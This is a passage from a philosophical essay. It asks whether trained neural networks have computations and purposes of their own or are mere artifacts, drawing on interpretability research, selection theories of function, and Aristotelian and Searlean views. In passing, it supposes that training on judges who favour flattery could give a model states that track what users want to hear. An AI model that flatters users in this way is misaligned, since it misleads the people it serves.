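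But the weights do settle that the neuron adds. The indeterminacy arises when we describe a neuron with three values as a gate with two. Méloux and colleagues fixed this kind of description in advance to test whether the usual standards of interpretability research pick out one explanation. They showed that these standards don't, but they did not show that there is no fact about what the neurons do. They suggest that an explanation may only need to predict and control the network, and they point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different things but make identical predictions. Physicists don't conclude from this that the motion of the planets depends on who describes it.

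### Any algorithm in any network

Another result from 2025 seems to revive Putnam's proof that a rock runs every program. To see what it adds, we need a case where finding an algorithm in a network is easy. Geiger and colleagues describe a tiny network that checks whether two numbers match. One neuron subtracts the second number from the first, another subtracts the first from the second, and each outputs 0 instead of a negative result. If the numbers match, both neurons output 0, and otherwise one outputs a positive number. So this pair of neurons holds the answer, which we can find by checking whether their outputs are equal.

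In large networks, researchers usually train a translation to find such answers. They run the network on one input, replace the part of its internal activity that the translation picks out with the corresponding part from a run on another input, and see whether the output changes as it would if the network were running the algorithm. Most researchers allow only linear translations, which roughly means that the translation can rotate the network's internal numbers but not bend or fold them.

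Sutter, Minder and colleagues removed this limit in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) and proved that any network that solves a task can then be translated into any algorithm for that task, given a few further assumptions, such as that no layer loses any information about the input. The proof doesn't cover networks with random weights, because it assumes that the network solves the task, but the researchers tested that case by experiment. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The algorithm checks the order in which the names appear and then chooses one. They used language models of several sizes that still had random weights and could not do the task at all. With a flexible translation, the replacements had the effects that the algorithm predicts in 100% of cases.

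A random network scrambles its input without losing it, so a complex enough translation can decode the sentence, work out the answer, and put the network into whatever state produces that answer. The translation computes the answer and the network contributes very little, as with Aaronson's waterfall that supposedly plays chess. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues tested the translation on names that were not in its training data, and it failed. This suggests that it had learned facts about particular names and had not found the algorithm in the network.

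As a model with 410 million weights learned the task, simpler and simpler translations were enough, but a linear translation came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained. Some physical fact about the trained weights must explain this, because the researchers tried the same kinds of translation at every stage.

### Limits on translations

If every translation is allowed, the claim that a network runs a particular algorithm has almost no content. Ruling out translations just because they give unwelcome answers would be arbitrary, so interpretability researchers have looked for limits they can defend on other grounds.

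The most common limit is to allow only linear translations. This assumes that networks store information in a simple geometrical form, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that they sometimes don't. Another possibility is to weigh a translation's accuracy against its complexity, but nobody has found a principled way to do this. Requiring a translation to work on new inputs seems more promising. Geiger and colleagues also think that questions about implementation are best studied in connection with generalisation and prediction. Requiring success on new inputs excludes the translation that failed on new names and doesn't refer to anyone's interests, but it may leave more than one translation.

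Three 2026 papers describe the remaining gaps more precisely. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* points out that a trivial explanation always exists, in which one part does everything and the others never change. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, a network and an algorithm can respond in exactly corresponding ways to every intervention without this showing where in the network each step of the algorithm takes place. *Position* argues that interpretability researchers should state the assumptions behind their causal claims. For example, someone who replaces part of a network's activity usually assumes that this part carries the whole effect, and that the replacement doesn't activate a pathway that is normally inactive.

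Such assumptions are a normal part of science. A doctor who blocks a nerve to find out what it does also assumes that the block doesn't affect other nerves. Further experiments can show that these assumptions are wrong. If the answer depended on what the researchers had decided to call the network, they couldn't get it wrong.

### An algorithm that nobody assigned

People do have to supply some of what the weights leave open. The researchers who trained the network to add modulo 113 decided that its symbols stand for numbers and that 12 is the right answer to 68 + 57. Without those decisions, the network would be no more an adder than a multiplier, and none of its outputs would count as mistakes. The network depends on people in these ways, which fits premise 2 well.

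But the researchers' intentions don't help with the other open questions. Nanda and colleagues wanted a network that gave correct answers and had no view in advance about how it should get them. If the weights leave open whether a network uses the Clock or the Pizza, we can't settle the question by asking its makers which one they meant, the way we could ask Kripke's programmer whether she meant plus or quus. The makers had to investigate the network themselves, and they could disagree about what they found.

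This is awkward for premise 2, which says that a thing performs a computation only relative to someone who assigns *that* computation to it or intends it. Nobody assigned or intended the addition of angles on five circles before Nanda and colleagues discovered it. If the network was adding angles all along, premise 2 is false as it stands. Searle could say that the network began adding angles only when they described it that way, but then their experiments would not be evidence about what it was doing during training.

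The defender has a better reply, based on chess. Players discovered, rather than decided, that a king and a rook can force checkmate against a lone king, but this is true only because of rules that people made. Similarly, engineers chose the code that turns charges into numbers, and the circles follow from that code together with the charges. On this view, interpretability researchers make real discoveries about something that depends on people.

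The reply seems right about the sines and cosines, since someone who didn't know the number code would find it hard to see a circle in rows of charges. It is less convincing about the ring of 113 places, which shows up in how the machine responds whatever code we use. The reply also changes the premise, since a network would still need someone to have assigned the digits, but not the computation it performs. This is Preston's version of observer-relativity, and it allows a trained network to carry out procedures that none of its makers or users has thought of.

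## Does training give a network purposes of its own?

Preston's version of observer-relativity allows for procedures that nobody intended. The narrower premises that suit Feser and Piccinini apply only to machines with no natural tendency to compute or no goals of their own, so neither premise would cover a trained network if training gave it purposes. Some theories of teleological function suggest that training might do this, because they hold that a thing's history can determine its purpose, whether or not anyone interprets it.

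### Functions from history

In *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories* (1984), the American philosopher Ruth Millikan explained what it takes for a thing to be *supposed* to do something. The Aristotelian philosopher Robert Koons, in *Design and Teleology*, simplifies her definition into three conditions. A thing is supposed to produce a certain effect in certain circumstances if:

1. it belongs to a family that reproduces, and some but not all members of the family have a certain feature;
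2. members with this feature have tended to produce the effect in those circumstances;
3. this connection helps to explain why the family survived and spread, and so why the thing itself exists.

Frogs that reliably detected flies ate better than frogs that snapped at shadows, so the detector in a living frog is supposed to pick out flies, and it malfunctions when it makes the frog strike at a pellet. Nobody set this standard, and it applies whether or not anyone knows about it. Karen Neander and others use similar theories to explain how a brain state can be about something. If natural selection favoured certain cells in the visual cortex because they respond to edges, then such a cell misrepresents what is there when it fires without an edge, as happens in some optical illusions.

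In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske argues that learning can produce functions that come from an animal's own life and not from its ancestors. Suppose a bird eats a brightly patterned butterfly, gets sick, and avoids that pattern from then on. A brain state that occurs whenever the pattern is in view now makes the bird turn away, and learning gave the state this effect because it signals the pattern. Dretske concludes that signalling the pattern has become the state's function. A fuel gauge's pointer also signals the fuel level, but it has that function only because people gave it one.

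A trained network's internal states change with experience, as the bird's do, but people build the network and put it to work, as they do with the gauge.

### From error to function

The network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add modulo 113 shows how a selection theory would apply. Early in training, some of its weights happen to place the numbers roughly on a circle, which slightly improves the answers. The training program calculates that strengthening those weights would improve the answers further, so it strengthens them. After thousands of such steps the circle is precise, and it is there because it improved the answers. On a selection theory, the circle is therefore for adding, for the same reason that the frog's detector is for detecting flies.

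*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes training in this way, as a form of artificial selection in which the function of a set of weights is its role in lowering the error. It also notes that mutations are random, while training adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the error. So a mutation spreads because it worked for earlier animals, whereas training changes a weight because a calculation predicts that the change will help. Training also doesn't require rival networks. To meet Millikan's conditions, we would have to treat the successive versions of one network as a family, each a slightly altered copy of the last. Dretske's theory fits better, since the bird also changes without competing against other versions of itself.

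A circuit may persist for reasons besides lowering error. Nanda's network had memorised the training pairs before it came to rely on its circles, so the circles had little error left to remove. They won out because the researchers also penalised large weights, and the circles produce the same answers with smaller ones. But keeping weights small isn't what the circles are for, just as an animal's stomach is for digesting even if it is small because a larger one would use too much energy.

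A further problem is that a history can fit more than one function. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) discusses an objection from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If the only small, dark, flying things around a creature are flies, evolution seems to favour detecting flies and detecting anything small, dark and flying equally. Similarly, Nanda's network was trained on fewer than a third of the possible sums, and that history fits both addition and any rival function that agrees with addition on those sums. A defender can answer that the circles lowered the error *by adding angles*, and they add angles in the same way for the other sums. This deals with the rival functions but not with relabelling, because the history of the weights is the same whether we call the network an adder or a multiplier.

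### Chatbots and the world

The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière make the fullest case that training gives a language model functions in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026). They ask whether a model's internal states can be about things outside language, such as dogs or uranium, whatever people read into its output. They answer that a state is about something if it carries information about that thing through some causal connection and a history of selection has given it the function of carrying that information.

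The first condition is fairly easy to meet. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, and human writing carries information about the world because people who live in the world produce it. A model gets this information secondhand, but most people who talk about enriched uranium also learned about it secondhand.

The second condition makes mistakes possible. Smoke can't be wrong about fire because it has no function to fail at. *The Vector Grounding Problem* illustrates how a model could acquire such a function with a simplified case of fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Human judges choose the more truthful of two answers, and a program adjusts the weights to make the preferred answers more likely. This strengthens internal states that carry information about the world and help to produce true answers. Success then depends on the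 facts as well as on which word usually comes next. The model may still make things up sometimes, because a state can fail at its function without losing it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that learning to predict text can be enough. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a model can often predict better by keeping track of the situation than by memorising descriptions. Othello-GPT, a network trained only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello, developed internal states that encode the position on the board and affect the moves it predicts. An Othello board is much simpler than the real world, and the two philosophers find their argument most plausible for such formal domains.

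They don't claim that these models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), which responds to the first version of their paper, asks why the connection to the world matters if it is not evidence of understanding. One answer is that the connection would contradict Searle and Feser, who hold that a computer's symbols have only the meaning that people give them. States with functions of this kind could be about uranium without anyone interpreting them, even in a machine with no mind.

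Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, objects that theories of this kind became credible by explaining animals, which suffer the consequences of their own failures. A frog that misses the fly goes hungry, whereas a chatbot that gets a fact wrong loses only a human judge's approval, so in Cojocariu's view its connection to the world comes from the judges. This objection seems strongest where the judges are mistaken. If most of them believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, training strengthens whatever makes the model agree. The model's states would then have the function of tracking what judges believe, which is often but not always true.

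Robots may be a partial exception. *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière with the same title as their paper, discusses systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images and language with records of movements. At least some of these systems' internal states persist because they help the system to act successfully. Attaching a finished language model to a robot would not be enough, because the movements would have played no part in selecting the model's states. For a robot trained with movements, dropping a cup can count as a failure even if nobody judges it to be one, although someone still decided that the robot should not drop cups.

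### The designers' objective

A reader who commented on the blog post compares language models with a PID controller, a simple device that keeps a machine at a set speed or temperature. Engineers adjust the internal states of both to guide successful behaviour, and people judge the success. If a controller's purpose is simply its engineers' purpose, it is hard to see why a more complicated adjustment should create a new purpose.

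Coelho Mollo and Millière write in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that models go through selection "at least to the same degree as other human artefacts", because designers make so many choices. This is weak support for the view that training gives a network purposes of its own. If Tarzan tried several knots and kept the one that held, the knot would have a history of selection too, but holding up a sleeper would still be an extrinsic end of the hammock. Coelho Mollo and Millière need the automatic part of training to add something that Tarzan's trials lack.

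Designers provide a network's organisation as well as its objective. According to *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026), selection theories explain what a state represents within a system that already makes organised use of its states, but not how that organisation arises. In a network, engineers decide in advance that each layer will act on the results of the one before it. Training then determines what passes between the layers.

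Still, a thing shaped for someone else's purpose can keep purposes of its own. Modern cows give as much milk as they do because farmers bred them for it, but a cow still grazes, avoids danger and suckles her calf if she gets the chance. Breeders may also produce a dog whose flat face appeals to buyers but makes it hard for the dog to breathe. Such a dog meets the breeder's standard and still does badly, so it must also have a standard of its own.

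Schools are similar. A government may put long division on the curriculum because it wants more engineers, and a teacher may reward a girl for getting the answers right. The girl learns it to please the teacher, later uses it to split the cost of a holiday with friends, and becomes a musician. It would be absurd to say that her arithmetic belongs to the government.

These comparisons show that a creature can be shaped by others' aims and still have ends of its own, but they don't show that training a network creates any ends. The cow's ancestors had ends before farmers bred them. The girl had wants before she went to school, and praise worked only because she wanted it. In training, a "reward" is only a number that a program uses to change the weights, and as far as anyone knows, an untrained network doesn't want it. So the network has no earlier ends for training to preserve, and a critic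 of the artifact argument has to show that training *produces* one.

Unintended functions are the best evidence that training gives a network purposes of its own. Suppose a company tells its judges to reward truthful answers, but the judges tend to prefer flattering ones. Training will then strengthen internal states that track what a user would like to hear. On a selection theory, those states are for flattery because that is what training rewarded, even though the company didn't intend it and the judges might deny it. Coelho Mollo and Millière think a model may even track features of the world that match no human concept, because its history is so unlike ours.

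So "the purpose is theirs" is too simple, if "purpose" means function in Millikan's sense. But an unintended function need not be an end of the network's own. The frog's detector helps the frog eat. It is not clear what a tendency to flatter would do for a network. The blog post says that a state must persist because the information it carries helps the system persist or reproduce. A company may well keep a flattering chatbot in service longer, but the network does nothing like hunting for food or healing a wound, the sort of activity that matters in organisms on Piccinini's account. Training doesn't keep the network as it was either, since every step overwrites some of its weights.

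Models already take part in training other models, which makes it harder to say who the designers are. *The Vector Grounding Problem* describes a common method in which engineers train a "reward model" to predict which answers human judges would prefer, and then train the chatbot to get high scores from it. Human preferences still guide the training, because the reward model imitates them. But a model could also choose the examples and the measure of error for its successor. The people who started the process might have intended only a better chatbot and never have heard of the objective that the model chose. A defender of the artifact argument who appeals to their intentions has to derive a very specific purpose from a very general intention. Appealing to the model's intentions instead would concede that a machine has purposes, which the argument is meant to deny. The defender can reasonably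 trace the objective back to people as long as their aims explain why the model chose it, but that explanation gets weaker with each generation that departs from those aims. Selection theories don't face this problem, since they refer to what the process rewarded, regardless of who or what chose it.

### Colds and training errors

Searle rejects the idea that selection of any kind creates purposes. He holds that even the heart is for pumping only relative to people who value survival. In *The Construction of Social Reality*, he offers the common cold as a counterexample to Millikan's definition. Colds spread germs, and there would be no more colds if they didn't. By Millikan's definition, spreading germs would be the function of colds, but we don't ordinarily think that a cold has a function. Searle doesn't object to giving the word a technical meaning, but he thinks that a function in that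 sense is just a certain causal history, and that we add the purpose.

The example is less damaging than it looks, because a biologist can reasonably say that sneezing serves the virus. Giving colds a function sounds odd mainly because we think of them from the patient's side. But the example shows that something can have a function in Millikan's sense without benefiting the thing it belongs to.

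Searle's view has more force for the word "error". The difference between a network's output and its target is an error only if the target is right, and people chose the target. If an engineer reversed one sign in the training program, training would push the network just as steadily toward the worst possible answers. A selection theorist would have to say that the resulting circuits are for giving wrong answers. This is consistent, and the function still doesn't depend on an observer, because the engineer's mistake really did shape the circuits. But "for" then describes only where the circuits came from, and any concern about whether the answers are right has to come from elsewhere.

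Unlike evolution, training has a programmer who could reverse the sign of the objective. But Searle thinks evolution has no purposes either, so his argument against purposes in circuits applies equally to hearts. He can therefore deny that training gives a network purposes of its own, but he can't use this to distinguish the network from a frog.

### What the network is now

Aristotelians do want to distinguish them, and they think selection theories misidentify the source of a thing's ends. Koons holds that a thing's ends come from its present powers. On his view, anything with the power to produce an effect in certain circumstances has that effect as a natural function, so even electrons have ends, because they have the power to repel one another.

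Koons makes three objections to theories like Millikan's, and they apply unevenly to networks. One is close to Feser's claim that reproduction can't be understood without ends. No organism makes an exact physical copy of itself, so we have to know its functions before we can recognise its offspring as reproductions. Engineers, however, copy a network's weights digit for digit. Searle would say that the digits depend on people, but engineers can copy them without knowing what the weights are for.

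Another objection is that functions appear one generation late. Koons imagines an early vertebrate, Sim, the first to have the brain structures responsible for consciousness. If being conscious requires that these structures function normally, and normal function requires a history of success, then Sim is not conscious but Sim's children are, even though their brains work the same way. In a network the delay might be a single training step. The first rough circle would have no function, and the circle that replaced it a moment later would have one. This is odd, but it seems much less objectionable for functions than for consciousness, because some other properties, such as being an heirloom, also depend on an object's past and not on how it works.

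Koons takes his last objection from the philosopher Alexander Pruss. In Pruss's example, a planet is exactly like Earth, except that at the moment of death friendly aliens move each organism to its own universe, the Great Grazing Ground, where it can have as many descendants as possible. No organism leaves more descendants than any other, so there is no natural selection. On Millikan's theory, no heart on that planet has a purpose, even though the history of hearts there matches their history on Earth in every detail. Koons calls this absurd, because what happens in the other universes has no effect on the planet.

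The equivalent case for a network would be a company that saved every old version of the weights and ran them all forever, so that no version died out. But each change to the weights would still have happened because it lowered the error, so a learning theory like Dretske's would assign the same functions as before. Training therefore avoids the Grazing Ground problem, because it doesn't depend on one version outlasting another.

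That leaves Koons's general complaint that a function of this kind belongs to a thing's past and not to the thing. For an Aristotelian, history can be good evidence of a thing's ends, but the thing has those ends because of what it is now. If vines that climbed got more light and left more seedlings, that helps us discover that climbing is one of a vine's ends. Similarly, a circuit that lasted through millions of training steps probably contributes something to the network's answers. Whether that contribution is an intrinsic end depends on whether the network has powers that are more than the sum of its parts' powers. Training changes the charges in the memory cells but not the powers of each transistor, so an Aristotelian has some reason to compare it to tuning a piano.

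But this view of history makes it difficult for an Aristotelian to use the argument about designers, because the company's choice of an objective is also a past event. If a thing's origin can't give it ends, then the fact that somebody planned it can't show that it has none. An Aristotelian can still cite the purposes the network serves for its present users, or the way it works now. Feser, who calls human making a secondary issue, would presumably agree.

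### The same machine without a history

The theories disagree most about the machine that formed by chance on the uninhabited planet. It has the same weights as a trained chatbot but was never trained.

| Theory | What training changes | The chance-made machine |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan and Neander | Gives circuits functions that follow from what the process rewarded, if versions of a network count as a family | Its circuits have no functions |
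| Dretske | Gives internal states functions, if the process counts as the network's own learning and not as the setting of a gauge | Its states have no functions yet |
| Piccinini | Makes the network able to serve people's goals, without giving it goals | Has no function until it serves someone |
| Searle | Changes the physical causes, but no purposes except those that people assign | The same as for the trained machine |
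| Koons | Creates ends only if the result is a new substance with powers of its own | Exactly the same ends as the trained machine |

Philosophers usually discuss this kind of case with a person in place of a chatbot. Swampman is an exact physical duplicate of an ordinary human, formed by chance. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses the problem he poses for theories that rely on evolutionary history. The philosopher Nicholas Shea accepts that Swampman's states would at first have no settled content, but thinks they could acquire it once he began to interact with his surroundings and learn from success and failure.

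The chance-made chatbot would not automatically acquire functions as Swampman does. As long as its weights stayed fixed, an astronaut could question it for years without giving its circuits this kind of history. If she started adjusting the weights after each good answer, its circuits would begin to acquire functions on Shea's view, and her preferences would determine which answers counted as good.

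## Does observer-relative computation make the machine an artifact?

If premise 2 is true, the machine that formed by chance on an uninhabited planet computes nothing until the astronaut treats its output as answers. It then becomes an AI system and so, by premises 1 and 3, an artifact. But an artifact in the Aristotelian sense gets both its form and its purpose from outside. The astronaut gave the machine a purpose without changing its form, which came about by chance. So even if Searle is right about computation, the machine may be less like a hammock than like a found stone used as a paperweight.

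### Paperweights

A stone on a desk is a paperweight only because somebody uses it to hold down papers. Searle would agree. Kroes reports in *Screwdriver Philosophy* that Searle thinks people impose functions on natural objects as well as on things they make for the purpose. But the stone is as heavy and hard as it was on the beach, and Feser counts stones among natural objects.

Premise 3 allows for this because it covers only things that are *what they are* relative to makers or users, and the stone was a stone before anyone put it on a desk. But this raises a problem for premise 1. An AI system is an AI system because of what it computes, just as a paperweight is a paperweight because it holds down papers. It doesn't follow that computing is what the machine *is*, any more than holding down papers is what the stone is. For premise 3 to apply, premise 1 has to mean that the machine has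 no nature apart from its computing, which assumes most of what the argument was supposed to prove.

Readers of Feser's 2023 essay argued about a similar stone. One asked why a rock he had hammered down to the size of his palm, to throw at a rabbit, should differ from an identical rock broken by natural forces. Another answered that both are artifacts once he throws them, because killing rabbits isn't part of what a rock naturally does. A third agreed, and added that using a cat to polish his shoes wouldn't make shoe-polishing part of the cat's essence. But the cat is a counterexample to the answer he agreed with, because if using something for a purpose makes it an artifact, then the cat is an artifact while he polishes his shoes with it.

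A defender could say that the stone and the paperweight on the desk are two things in the same place, as some philosophers say of a statue and its clay. The paperweight would then be an artifact, since there is nothing more to it than its use, while the stone would still be a natural object. An AI system could likewise be an artifact while the machine in the same place had a nature of its own, and we could conclude nothing about the machine from the argument.

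*Artefacts and Collective Intentionality* calls Searle's claim that being a screwdriver is observer-relative "either false or trivial". People deliberately gave the screwdriver its shape and size, and that would still be true if everyone forgot what screwdrivers were for. If an artifact is something people deliberately shaped, the hammered rock is an artifact, but the rock that someone merely picked up is not. Data centres also qualify, because people etched the chips and wired the racks. This reason for calling them artifacts doesn't depend on premise 2.

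### Neurons that sort digits

A living system is a better test than a stone, because stones don't do much. The Australian company Cortical Labs makes a unit called the CL1, which keeps about 800,000 human neurons alive on a grid of electrodes. According to Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*, the company grows the neurons from stem cells, which it makes from a little blood or skin, rather than taking them from brains. In a company video, 200,000 neurons on a chip play *Doom*, a 1993 shooting game, but they play clumsily and their character often dies. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) describes a prototype in Singapore that combines twenty CL1 units, or about 16 million neurons. Nobody has published benchmarks comparing it with ordinary servers.

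Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks*, used one such culture to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They shrank each image to 16 pixels, one for each of 16 electrodes. In their most successful method, each pixel's brightness set the spacing between short electrical pulses. They recorded the cells' responses to digits with known labels and used the recordings to train a program, the decoder, to label each response "0" or "1". As feedback, they then followed each correct label with a brief, rapid train of pulses and each wrong one with four seconds of slow pulses. The best session got 95.6% of the digits right, while other ways of encoding the images got between 51% and 63%. Guessing would get about 50%. These figures come from a single culture, and the researchers tried the best method in 55 sessions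 but no other method in more than seven.

The experiment illustrates premise 2, since no pattern of firing meant "0" until the researchers trained a decoder to read it that way. We can therefore grant that the culture sorts digits only relative to the researchers. But the neurons take in nutrients, grow connections and fire whether or not anyone interprets their firing. Using them to compute doesn't make them artifacts, just as using a vine as a rope doesn't make the vine an artifact.

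*Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026) makes it easier to separate what the people contribute from what the cells contribute. The researchers connected 26 cultures to a simulated six-by-six grid where an agent looks for food by smell. The rate of stimulation encoded whether the smell was strongest to the left, in front, or to the right or behind. The researchers divided part of the electrode grid into three regions and assigned one to moving forward, one to turning left and one to turning right. The agent took the action assigned to the region whose firing was highest relative to its usual level. Zhou and colleagues write that task settings are "often arbitrary" and that feedback rewards what is favourable "from the perspective of the designer".

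But they kept all these assignments fixed during each trial, so any change in behaviour came from the cells. With the best 1% of settings, the agent's actions matched the smell more and more closely over five rounds. When the researchers shuffled which region stood for which action, or used fluid with no cells in it, the match did not improve. With the worst 1% of settings, the match got worse over time, which the researchers take as evidence that the cells were adapting in a way that didn't suit the task. An Aristotelian could say that the cells have tendencies of their own and that finding the food is only a purpose people give them.

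This shows that the *cells* are natural, but the culture does the computing. People spread the cells over the electrodes and keep them fed, in some cases by changing the fluid by hand every day. A vine replaces its own cells, but people will have to replace the neurons in the Singapore rack when they die after about six months. Brett Kagan, the company's chief scientific officer, told Scientific American that the culture isn't an animal or "anything even as complex as an insect" but "a system". An Aristotelian can plausibly class it as an artifact made of living materials, like the hammock that Tarzan ties from living vines.

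That seems right for cultures like these, but not because of computation. Suppose the researchers had instead trained a pigeon to peck one key when it saw a 0 and another when it saw a 1. By premise 2, the pigeon's computing would depend on people just as the culture's does. But the pigeon is a natural substance, and training it to peck wouldn't change that. So observer-relative computing can't be what makes the culture an artifact.

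A defender may object that a pigeon isn't an AI system, because the "A" stands for "artificial". But if AI systems are by definition things people have made, then all AI is artificial by definition, and the argument is unnecessary. The definition also doesn't settle whether a made thing can have a nature of its own, as Feser allows that water made in a laboratory does.

### The forgotten server

Feser says that Tarzan's hammock becomes an aggregate when Tarzan forgets it and it falls into a tangle. By then, Tarzan has stopped using it and it has lost its shape. To see which change matters, imagine that a company leaves a server in a locked cupboard, where it keeps its shape and goes on answering test questions that a program sends it every hour. Eventually everyone who knew about it dies.

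If something is an artifact only while someone has a purpose for it, the server is now an aggregate, like a heap of stones. On Searle's view it has also stopped computing, although it responds to each question as before. If an electrician finds it next year and puts it to use, it will become an artifact again without any change inside it. If a past purpose is enough, the server has been an artifact all along, like a screwdriver at the bottom of a lake. Feser's hammock example doesn't settle which is right, because the hammock loses its user and its shape at the same time.

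The case does not refute the conclusion that all AI is artifact, because if the server stops being an artifact when nobody has a purpose for it, then by premise 2 it also stops being an AI system. But the case does show that people's purposes can affect whether a thing is an artifact or an aggregate, but not whether it is a natural substance. A vine remains a natural substance even if everybody forgets it. To show that the server isn't a natural substance, we need to show that it lacks a substantial form, and whether it has one depends on its powers.

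### Feser's replicants

Feser (2015) takes the questions in this order in *Aristotle watches Blade Runner*, which asks what an Aristotelian should say about replicants. In the film *Blade Runner*, the Tyrell Corporation manufactures replicants, which look and act like human beings, to serve as slaves. Feser is answering the philosopher Ross Barham, who thinks it is easier to say what replicants are for than what human beings are for. Aristotle finds a natural thing's ends by observing how it characteristically behaves, and his answer for human beings is a life guided by reason. Barham objects that agency, morality and love seem equally good candidates, that people often act irrationally, that some people will lack whatever trait one proposes, and that replicants may be as rational as we are. Feser replies that agency, morality and love are all forms of rationality, and that only a rational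 being can act irrationally. A person whose brain damage prevents reasoning still tends toward it by nature, just as a dog that has lost a leg is still by nature four-legged. These replies leave the objection about replicants still to be answered.

Replicants are fictional, so Feser thinks there is no fact about what they are, and he considers two possibilities. If they have only accidental forms, like clocks or computers, they no more reason than a statue of a man sees, and their apparent rationality is "observer-relative", a projection of the people who programmed them. If they have substantial forms, it is plausible that they really reason, feel and want things. That would make them rational animals, which is Aristotle's definition of human beings, so Feser concludes that they would be human beings with "very exotic origins", rather like clones.

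On either possibility, Feser starts with the kind of form a replicant has and infers whether its rationality is observer-relative. The three-premise argument goes the other way, from observer-relative computation to the conclusion that the machine is an artifact. So the replicant passage doesn't support that argument, even though it contains both ideas. For Feser, being an artifact explains why the rationality is observer-relative, so he can't also use observer-relativity to prove that something is an artifact.

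Feser's evidence about the replicants' form doesn't involve computation either. They consist at least partly of biological material, and apparently even an X-ray couldn't distinguish one from a human, so the detective has to use a complicated psychological test. Feser thinks this suggests they have the unity of a living body, and he doesn't treat their design by a company as evidence against it. If they did have substantial forms, we could learn nothing about what was good for them from the company's plan to use them as slaves.

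The two possibilities don't cover every case that matters for AI. A chatbot with a substantial form would not have to be rational or an animal. It might have a nature the way copper does, with real powers but nothing like a mind. So proving that chatbots don't think would not show that they are artifacts.

### Can a maker give a thing a nature?

If replicants could be human beings, a thing could have a manufacturer and also a nature of its own. Feser might seem to rule this out in his 2016 paper, where he writes that natural objects are not a kind of artifact, so God does not relate to them as an "artificer", or craftsman. He is criticizing the English clergyman William Paley, who compared the maker of living things to a watchmaker. Feser thinks this comparison treats organisms as if someone had imposed their purposes from outside.

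In *God is an Artificer*, a reply to the paper, the Dominican theologian Simon Francis Gaine points out that Aquinas did call God an artificer and described natural things as "in a certain way the artefacts of God himself". But Aquinas saw important differences between God and human craftsmen. A carpenter works on wood that already exists, and may cut it with an axe that someone else made, while God makes things from nothing, gives them their forms and powers, and keeps them in existence. Gaine concludes that God can give a thing a substantial form and intrinsic ends, so a tree can be God's artifact and still have a nature of its own.

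Gaine isn't defending Paley, since he also distinguishes trees from watches. The consequence for premise 3 doesn't depend on believing in God, because someone could without contradiction plan a thing, make it for a purpose and give it a nature. On Aquinas's view, a tree also depends on its maker at every moment for being a tree. If "only relative to makers" covered this kind of dependence, premise 3 would make everything except God an artifact. So the premise must mean only that the thing has no form beyond what makers or users have in mind for it. Whether this is true of a computer is again a question about its form.

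The reply gives no reason to think engineers can do what Aquinas says God does, and Gaine stresses that human makers can't. But people can bring a natural substance into existence without designing its nature. A chemist who burns hydrogen to make water sets up the conditions under which hydrogen and oxygen combine. Engineers similarly set up the conditions for training and let the process determine the weights. The comparison would support counting the network as a natural substance only if training, like burning hydrogen, produced something with powers its ingredients lacked.

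### Robots made from frog cells

Cooper thinks AI is already making the distinction between artifacts and natural substances less clear. He describes the traditional view that a wind-up toy moves by itself only because someone else gave it that motion, while an animal has an inner source of motion that belongs to it essentially. He argues that some AI agents now act with very little human input, and that some robots can reproduce. He admits that these machines don't come to be by nature, so he doesn't call them natural substances. He proposes a spectrum between artifacts and natural substances, along which AI systems can move in either direction as they develop.

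His example of robots that reproduce is xenobots, which researchers made from frog cells. The cells were alive and could divide before anyone made robots out of them. Xenobots may well belong somewhere between artifacts and organisms, but the frog cells are a better explanation of that than any AI. Like the neurons on the CL1, xenobots are evidence about a living material, not about machines in general.

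Acting with little human input is also weaker evidence than Cooper suggests. A thermostat can run a heating system for years without anyone touching it. Aristotle asked whether the source of a thing's changes belongs to it because of what it is. For an AI agent, this depends on whether computing is part of what the machine is, and according to premise 2, people supply the computing. If premise 2 is true, it answers Cooper on this point, but it doesn't by itself show that a machine is an artifact.

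Cooper considers an objection that the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig calls the "finality argument". According to this argument, an AI can never be fully autonomous because it would have no reason to change the final goal its creator gave it, and so never will. Cooper replies that AI systems will become more autonomous, and that nobody has shown free will to be impossible for them. An Aristotelian could reply more simply that acorns don't change their final goals either. Although a fixed goal may count against free will, a thing with a fixed goal can still have a nature. To deny that an AI has a nature on these grounds, one would have to show that a goal from a creator can't be the thing's own, and Gaine's account of Aquinas is a reason to doubt that.

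Feser would probably reject the spectrum, because on his account a thing's powers either reduce to those of its parts or they don't. Cooper's proposal fits better with Corkum's reading of Aristotle, which treats artifacts as substances, but less fundamental ones. Even so, a thing's place on the spectrum would have to depend on more than how long it can run unattended.

### The only candidate

The defender can make a better argument by dropping premise 3. A rack of chips conducts electricity, gives off heat and stores charges, and so do its parts. The whole rack seems to differ from its parts because it can write an essay or prove a theorem, but if premise 2 is true, it does these things only relative to people. Since computation was the only candidate for the rack's nature, the rack has no nature of its own. People built it for a purpose, so it is an artifact.

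This version successfully uses premise 2 to remove the evidence most likely to persuade people that a chatbot is more than its parts. It doesn't imply that pigeons or paperweights are artifacts, because they have natures for other reasons. But it is an argument by elimination, so it needs independent evidence that the hardware's physical powers reduce to those of its parts and that no other candidate remains.

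For digital chips, the evidence about the parts is good. Engineers measure how individual transistors behave and use the results to predict what a circuit with many of them will do. When a chip doesn't behave as expected, they look for a faulty part or a mistake in their model of the parts, not for a new power of the whole. Training changes the charges the chip stores but not its transistors.

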